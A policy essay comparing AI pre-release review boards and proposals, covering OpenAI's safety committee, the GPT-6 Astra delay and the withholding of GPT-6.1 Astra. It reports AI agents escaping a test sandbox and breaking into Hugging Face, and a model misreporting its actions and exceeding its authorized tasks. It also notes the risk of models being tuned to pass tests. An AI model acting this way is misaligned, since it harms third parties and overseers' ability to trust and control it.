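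OpenAI let the government review GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, before releasing it in September 2026. Altman acknowledged that the company did not have to take part. A company may cooperate because it wants government contracts or fears stricter rules later. But officials who depend on an invitation, as the FDA's outside experts do, may hesitate to object.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

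An outside auditor could give the committee at OpenAI an independent check on what managers tell it, which it seems to lack. How much the accord adds depends on whether the auditors can see test results and internal messages, or only the company's description of its procedures. The FBI's Woods rules also looked sound on paper. The committee itself might have a veto, or it might only receive a briefing every few months. The accord was eight days old on October 7, 2026, too recent to have produced a record.

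### Two formal delays

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a company board has held up a model. He gave it in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

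Kolter's testimony partly answers critics such as Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told reporters in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter had an interest in defending the committee, but he was testifying under oath about events he knew firsthand. His account is also plausible because it resembles how the surveillance court works, where much of the pressure comes from questions about a draft.

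The testimony doesn't include enough information to calculate a refusal rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many models the committee reviewed. Two delays would be 20 percent of ten reviews but 5 percent of forty. Outsiders also don't know how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything before release. A delay would be substantive review if OpenAI spent a month strengthening a model's safeguards, but might not be if it spent a week waiting for a missing document.

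A company may be able to bypass its reviewers. In the same trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This was one side's allegation, and OpenAI released that model in 2023, before the committee existed. If it is true, a board's power to refuse would have been useless, because nobody would have asked the board.

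### The Astra delay and the Hugging Face attack

On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also delaying GPT-6 Astra itself and tightening the security of its tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks, held back some larger training runs for longer, and strengthened the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI then concluded that the remaining risk was low enough and released Astra on September 3, restricting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

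Delaying a model and then restricting access to it is a milder remedy than refusing to release it, but it changed what the public received. Anthropic had done something similar in June, when it released a safer version of its most capable hacking model, Mythos. In its account, OpenAI credits these steps to the company and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether the committee insisted on all, some or none of them.

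The delay followed a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain recounts from OpenAI's report that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was not required. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

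Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. Its remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so on paper it included the tests. But the staff had to decide within days whether to stop a test, and none of their choices involved a release, which would normally go to the committee. A board that mainly reviews launches can miss harm a model does before anyone proposes to launch it.

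OpenAI also lacked a published standard for judging Astra. It was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, because the framework didn't specify safeguards for models that dangerous. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI placed Astra at that level for hacking without first updating the framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, but a committee reviewing the release in early September would still have had to judge the safeguards without a standard that OpenAI had set in advance.

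### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. It had intended to launch the model in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model did not always accurately report what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the original Wall Street Journal story, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It did worse on these measures than the model it was meant to replace.

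Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. Jain also said that a model trained to stop whenever it is unsure can become lazy about finishing its work, and that Astra had improved on laziness.

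These accounts attribute the decision to the company and do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee might have objected, managers might have dropped the model before the committee had to decide, or the two might have agreed. Management seems to have made the decision, because a manager announced it and based it on the company's own tests. This is also consistent with OpenAI's normal procedure under the Preparedness Framework, in which a group of staff advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and the committee can review their decision.

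But the committee may still have played a role. Kolter testified that its questions had delayed models without a formal request, so managers could have withdrawn this one after a difficult briefing. They could also have withdrawn it without asking the committee, because they expected it to object. That would be anticipatory compliance, and the committee would deserve some of the credit for the withdrawal.

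Management had other reasons to be careful, though. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, and another misbehaving model would have been very damaging. The company also had less to lose by withholding the model because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and it expected its later models to be more capable still. Withholding it was still a sacrifice, since OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often introduced new products, was the next day. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have made the company do so if its managers had wanted to go ahead.

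### No refusal found

The public record includes two formal requests for delay, an unknown number of informal ones, and several decisions by management to delay, restrict or withhold a model. It includes no case of a board at a leading AI company refusing a release that management wanted. Such a refusal may have happened privately, so the lack of a public case is strong evidence against one only if outsiders would probably have heard about it.

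Suppose that before looking at the record, someone thinks there is a chance r that at least one board has refused a release, and that a refusal would become public with probability p. If nothing has become public, then

chance that a refusal happened anyway = r × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − r × p).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a refusal has occurred. If a refusal would become public 90 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance of a hidden one to about 9 percent. If it would become public only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still 44 percent, so silence is weak evidence. These figures are invented, but 20 percent is probably closer to the truth than 90. Courts publish their decisions in capital cases. A company need not announce that it built a model, let alone that its board rejected it, and Kolter's two delays became public because Musk sued.

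OpenAI could answer some of these questions in its first public report on progress toward its mission, due around the end of October 2026. Its agreements with the attorneys general require such a report each year. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and how the committee halted or delayed a model, what staff and money the committee has, and when it learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack. If the report listed the models the committee reviewed and the result for each, outsiders could calculate a refusal rate for an AI deployment board for the first time, though the list would not show what the committee had missed.

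## Would the proposed AI deployment boards review in substance?

Some of the proposed boards could stop a dangerous release, but none has a settled way to decide which releases are too dangerous. In 2026, AI companies, think tanks and a group of students published plans for reviewing AI systems before people use them. The plans differ most in what happens when the reviewer objects.

### Boards that could only advise

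OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. Under it, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal center that evaluates AI models. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the deadline set by the law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) reprints and critiques the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

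*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes another advisory board, for an AI company that sells to governments. It sets two limits. A human must control each decision to use force, and the AI must not profile people from bulk data unless they are already identified subjects of an investigation. Seven reviewers, mostly AI researchers, would examine contracts that might cross either limit. The chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead with a contract despite an adverse finding, but would have to explain why in writing.

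Under the framework, a company lawyer would attend the board's deliberations. This is meant to make the findings attorney-client privileged, so that a plaintiff could not force the company to hand them over. Employees who work on AI would see only yearly totals, including how often leaders had overridden the board. An employee assigned to a project could also ask whether leaders had overridden a finding against it, and could then refuse to work on it without losing their job. Such refusals could put pressure on a company that struggles to replace its researchers. But the company could waive the privilege only when the record helped it in court, and no outsider could check the approvals.

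A company could give its own ethics board more power than this. But management can dismiss the members of an internal board, and even an external board may struggle to make its decisions binding, because a court will usually award compensation for a broken contract instead of ordering the company to comply. Special shares give firmer rights, such as the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect directors. A board with neither contractual rights nor special shares can do little except object or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

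### Boards that could block a release

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body that would start as an adviser and could later gain a veto. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent members would hold a majority on its board of technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework* adds that the body would update the tests every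 quarter at first and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Sexton (2026) makes a similar case in *Check Before Launch*, written for the Washington think tank Third Way. Review would be mandatory, and a model that failed could not reach the public. Either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors would vet models. Decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model before everyone else.

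In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, five Dartmouth students (Verma, Salha and colleagues) propose a new federal agency with a board of experts in fields from computer science and medicine to philosophy and civil rights. They sort AI systems into three tiers by use. A writing assistant would face little more than disclosure rules, a tool that screens job applicants would need bias tests and a yearly audit, and police facial recognition would go before the board. The text is inconsistent about whether the board reviews every system or only the top tier. The students put consumer chatbots in the lowest tier, but companies release many of their most capable models as general-purpose chatbots. If the board reviews only the top tier, a model that could help someone attack a power grid might never reach it.

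*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards, and government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices. A senior official could order an immediate halt in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Developers would also have to write conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks. If the examiners and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the release would wait until they resolved the disagreement.

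### How the designs compare

"Unclear" in these tables means that published descriptions of the proposal leave the point open.

| Proposal | Who decides on release | On what evidence | Who argues against release | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI's tests of the model and its safeguards | Nobody assigned | The developer may release |
| Hassabis's standards body | The developer at first, later the body | Tests for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities | Unclear | Unclear |
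| Sexton | CAISI or licensed auditors | An independent evaluation, with advice from intelligence agencies | Nobody assigned | No rule |
| Verma and colleagues | The agency and its board | Bias tests, audits and product review, depending on the tier | Nobody assigned | No rule |
| ARI | The developer, within federal standards | Government tests and inspections | Nobody assigned | A disputed safeguard holds up release |
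| Contracts framework | The chief scientist or chief executive | Contract terms, deployment plans and legal analysis | Nobody assigned | The contract may proceed |

| Proposal | What the reviewer can order | Who can override it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing, it only recommends | The developer | The developer discloses the findings and its response |
| Hassabis's standards body | Eventually, no U.S. release without a pass | Unclear | Unclear |
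| Sexton | No release for a model that fails | Unclear | As much of the evaluation as practicable |
| Verma and colleagues | Suspension, recall or prohibition | Unclear | No rule for the board's reasons |
| ARI | A halt, specific safeguards, a recall or a penalty | A court, for emergency orders | Safety frameworks and yearly totals, while developers publish test results |
| Contracts framework | Nothing about the contract itself | The chief scientist or chief executive | Yearly totals, for AI staff only |

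None of the five plans with a settled answer gives anyone the job of arguing against release. A developer will send engineers and lawyers who know the model well and want to launch it, so the reviewers would have to both look for weaknesses and judge them. ARI comes closest to supplying an opponent. If private auditors eventually join the examinations, two examiners would assess each kind of risk, and any marked disagreement would trigger a review. But both could miss the same problem. A board could supply an opponent at little expense by assigning one of its own staff to argue for delay.

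Under the contracts framework, a company may sign a contract if the board has said nothing after ten business days, but the board has some control over the timing. The ten days begin only when the board confirms that it has complete documents, and it defines what counts as complete. It can add ten more days by issuing a written hold. If fewer than four members remain, new contracts that need prior review have to wait.

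### A deadline that lets developers ship

OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI much less protection against delay. Khan argues that because CAISI could not block a release, and developers could ship once the deadline passed, the review would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to finish on time. It would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The effect on dangerous flaws depends on three things:

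share of flaws fixed before release = share of models tested in time × share of flaws that testers find × share of findings that developers act on.

Suppose that CAISI can finish three evaluations in 30 days, and that five developers submit a model in the same month. (Khan counts roughly five developers at the frontier.) Two of the five models then go out untested. If testers find 80 percent of the dangerous flaws and developers act on half of what they find, the share fixed is

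60 percent × 80 percent × 50 percent = 24 percent.

Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension by default when it runs late. With 20 more days, CAISI could finish the other two models, and the share would rise to 40 percent. If CAISI could also block release until the developer fixed each known flaw, the share would rise to 80 percent. The blocking power without the extension would give only 48 percent, because CAISI can't object to a flaw it hasn't had time to find.

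An extension helps when developers submit several models at once, but not if they always submit more than CAISI can test, because the backlog would keep growing. Developers could also make the problem worse by submitting during a busy month or answering questions slowly. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Khan expects experts' salaries to limit CAISI more than computing power does, because it competes with AI companies for the same people.

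The 50 percent is the weakest number in this example. A company that launched a model against a published federal warning would worry about how its customers would react, and about a lawsuit if something went wrong. It might therefore act on nearly every serious finding, and the advisory review would then be substantive without a veto. Khan accepts that disclosure and liability could work for most of the blueprint, but not for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe does not undo it. The untested models are also a problem for the more optimistic view, since there would be no finding to publish and nothing for customers to react to.

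### What would count as an excessive release?

A deployment board would have to decide whether the risk of a release is excessive. It could compare that risk with the benefits, with earlier releases or with a fixed limit.

Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, favors testing modeled on the way the FDA weighs the costs and benefits of drugs. On that approach, a release is excessive if

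chance of harm × size of harm > benefit.

Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $1 billion, and the worst plausible misuse would cost $1 trillion. The board should refuse if the chance of that misuse is above 1 in 1,000. But an evaluator might be unable to tell whether the chance is closer to 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of $100 million, or 1 in 100, an expected loss of $10 billion. The calculation works better for harms that happen often enough to count. Weighing benefits against harms in this way also raises a question of fairness that mostly doesn't arise with drugs, because the patients who take a drug bear most of its risk and get most of its benefit. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

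Comparing a model with earlier releases avoids putting a price on disaster. It also answers a complaint about unequal treatment. Sexton points out that the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 but treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although the two had similar capabilities. The trouble is that every approval becomes a precedent. If each new model is allowed to carry 10 percent more risk than the last, ten releases later the accepted risk is

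1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times the original.

If a board compares each new model only with those that went on sale, the risk it accepts could rise gradually without any single step looking excessive. Kaufman-Osborn had the same worry about courts that justify each death sentence by citing the previous one. ARI's blueprint tries to prevent such a rise by not letting the required margin of safety fall from one review of the standards to the next. A board could also include in its comparisons models that developers or reviewers held back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

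The third possibility is a fixed limit, which resembles inherent proportionality because it doesn't depend on other cases. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would score each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. Every score has to reach a threshold that regulators have set for that place and purpose:

approve only if the lowest of the five scores ≥ the threshold.

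If the threshold for every score is 70, a system scoring 90, 85, 88, 72 and 91 would pass. Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the threshold. If the 72 could be wrong by 5 points, the system would fail, even though its average is 85. Because each score must pass separately, a developer can't offset weak human control with good results elsewhere. But Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so a score of 100 must mean the safest, or the most dangerous systems would pass most easily.

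A fixed limit also needs reliable measurements. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that the science of testing advanced models is not settled. Models soon reach the top score on existing tests, and published results often don't state their uncertainty. A precise threshold could therefore give a false impression of safety.

For catastrophic risks, a fixed limit still seems the best main test. Refusing one model may prevent little harm if an equally dangerous rival is already on sale, but that is also a reason to review the rival again. Comparison with earlier models is more useful for checking the board's consistency, and cost-benefit analysis is better suited to ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot.

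### One release under two designs

A hypothetical release shows how much the rules for delay and disagreement matter. A developer submits a model 30 days before it plans to launch, and the law gives the reviewer 30 days to review it. On day 20, testers report that they can trick the model into helping with a cyberattack in one attempt out of ten. The developer says their method is unrealistic and that its own tests found a rate of one in a hundred. Both sides agree to new tests, which will finish on day 40. If the testers are right, fixing the model will take ten more days.

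Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer can launch on day 30 because CAISI has not completed its evaluation. If the new tests support CAISI, the public has a vulnerable model for 20 days before the fix arrives. Under ARI's blueprint, the dispute over the safeguard delays the launch. The fixed model comes out on day 50 if the testers are right, but if they are wrong, the model comes out on day 40, ten days later than necessary.

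| | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Testers are right | Launch on day 30, fix on day 50 | Fixed model launches on day 50 |
| Testers are wrong | Launch on day 30, no harm done | Launch on day 40, ten days lost |

Which design does better depends on how likely the testers are to be right and how much harm the vulnerable model would do. Suppose that each day of delay costs users and the developer $10 million. Write p for the chance that the testers are right and H for the harm in those 20 days, in millions of dollars. Waiting is better if

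p × H > p × 200 + (1 − p) × 100.

If the testers are as likely to be right as wrong, waiting is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $300 million. If they have only a 10 percent chance of being right, the harm would have to exceed $1.1 billion. A large cyberattack could plausibly reach either figure, but many less serious flaws would not, so a board that delayed a release over every disagreement would do more harm than good.

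Sexton's plan to give defenders of critical infrastructure first access suggests a compromise. On day 30 the developer could release the model to them alone, so they could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems while the tests continued. The case for waiting is much stronger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Nobody can recall published weights, so a fix on day 50 would not end the harm.

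The example also shows a gap in ARI's design. The blueprint sets no time limit for settling a dispute over a safeguard, though emergency orders have a strict one and need a court's approval to continue. An examiner who kept asking for more tests could delay a release for months without having to show a judge substantial evidence of harm. A deadline that a court could extend would close that gap without letting the developer win by waiting.

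### Where the comparison with capital review breaks down

Deployment boards would have few cases to compare. New Jersey's court had 246 death-eligible murders and still struggled to find enough similar ones. If five developers each released four major models a year, a board would see 20 in its first year, and a model from January might be a poor comparison by December. Quarterly changes to the tests would make older scores even less useful.

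A board does have a large advantage over a court, though, because evaluators can run a new test on an old model if the developer has kept it, while nobody can rerun an old murder trial under new rules. They could test the last five releases alongside the new one and compare the results directly. A board also doesn't have to weigh a defendant's childhood or the grief of a victim's relatives, so much of what makes murders hard to compare doesn't arise, although how people will use a model is still hard to predict.

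A capital court reviews a sentence after the jury has chosen it, but most of the proposed boards would act before a model is released, which makes them more like the surveillance court. They would have to predict what a model will do when millions of people use it, and the developer may change the model the following week. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's testing and monitoring over time instead of approving a single version of a model. A board that took this advice would catch some problems that no review before release could find, but it would need the power to recall a model after release.

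A defendant given an excessive death sentence is a party to the case and has a lawyer. The people at risk from an AI model are mostly strangers to its developer and do not know that a review is happening, so they are less likely to appeal if the board misses an excessive risk. The lack of an opposing party is therefore a more serious defect in these plans than it would be in a capital appeal.

Wrongful refusals also have different consequences. If a court wrongly finds a death sentence disproportionate, the defendant normally still serves a long prison term. If a board wrongly refuses a model, people lose its benefits, which might include finding a security flaw or speeding up medical research.

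The same few companies would come before a board repeatedly, so they could learn to pass its tests without making their models safer. A comment under Marcus's post cites the precedent of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The commenter concludes that AI tests would have to be secret and changeable, which other people might reasonably see as unaccountable. Hassabis's unseen tests have the same drawback. A board could publish each set of tests after retiring it, so outsiders could judge whether the tests had been fair.

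### The case against a strong veto

A board with a veto could slow useful technology. Sexton, who wants mandatory review, concedes that AI developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. Hassabis's 30-day limit would keep the delay short, but it might leave too little time to resolve a serious disagreement. Delay is a weaker objection to a veto that expires unless the board gives new reasons than to an open-ended one.

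Review could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can most easily afford it. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to join the leading developers. The size of this effect depends on which companies the law covers and who pays for the review. ARI's spending threshold and Hassabis's exemption for startups would spare small companies at first, but a company that outgrew them would face the full cost all at once. A public fund for first-time applicants could reduce that burden.

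Established companies might also influence the standards. Khan warns that if developers help write the tests, an apparently neutral law could enforce the industry's preferences. Nguyen and colleagues compare a standards body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose products they rated. They propose using only non-industry money to define what "safe" means and spending the companies' contributions on shared testing tools. ARI would allow private auditors only under government supervision. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

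A veto in one country may also have limited reach. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why Chinese developers would submit to an American body. Access to the U.S. market gives some of them a reason, but it does little to stop a developer abroad from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. If an American company has to wait while a foreign rival releases something equally dangerous, the company may lose customers without anyone being safer. This is a good argument for international agreement but a weaker one against testing American models, because several of the most capable models come from American companies.

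Political control is the most serious objection, because something like it has already happened. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government issued an export order that effectively cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton suggests that Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have played a part, though nobody has established that. ARI claims that the administration regularly blocks releases on criteria it has not specified.

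These events could count for or against a formal board. A legal veto might give a president a more reliable way to punish a disfavored company. This risk is especially high under the Dartmouth proposal, because the president would nominate the board's members and no term would last longer than four years, so one president could replace the whole board in a single term. Congress would have to confirm the nominees, but a friendly majority might not resist. But Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a law that set clear criteria and required published reasons would constrain a power that now has few limits.

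Courts could also constrain officials. Under ARI's blueprint, officials would have to show a judge evidence of severe harm to keep an emergency halt in place, so a grudge against the developer would not be enough. But an administration might also let a friendly company release a model that its own examiners considered dangerous, and the blueprint gives nobody outside the government a way to ask a court to stop the release.
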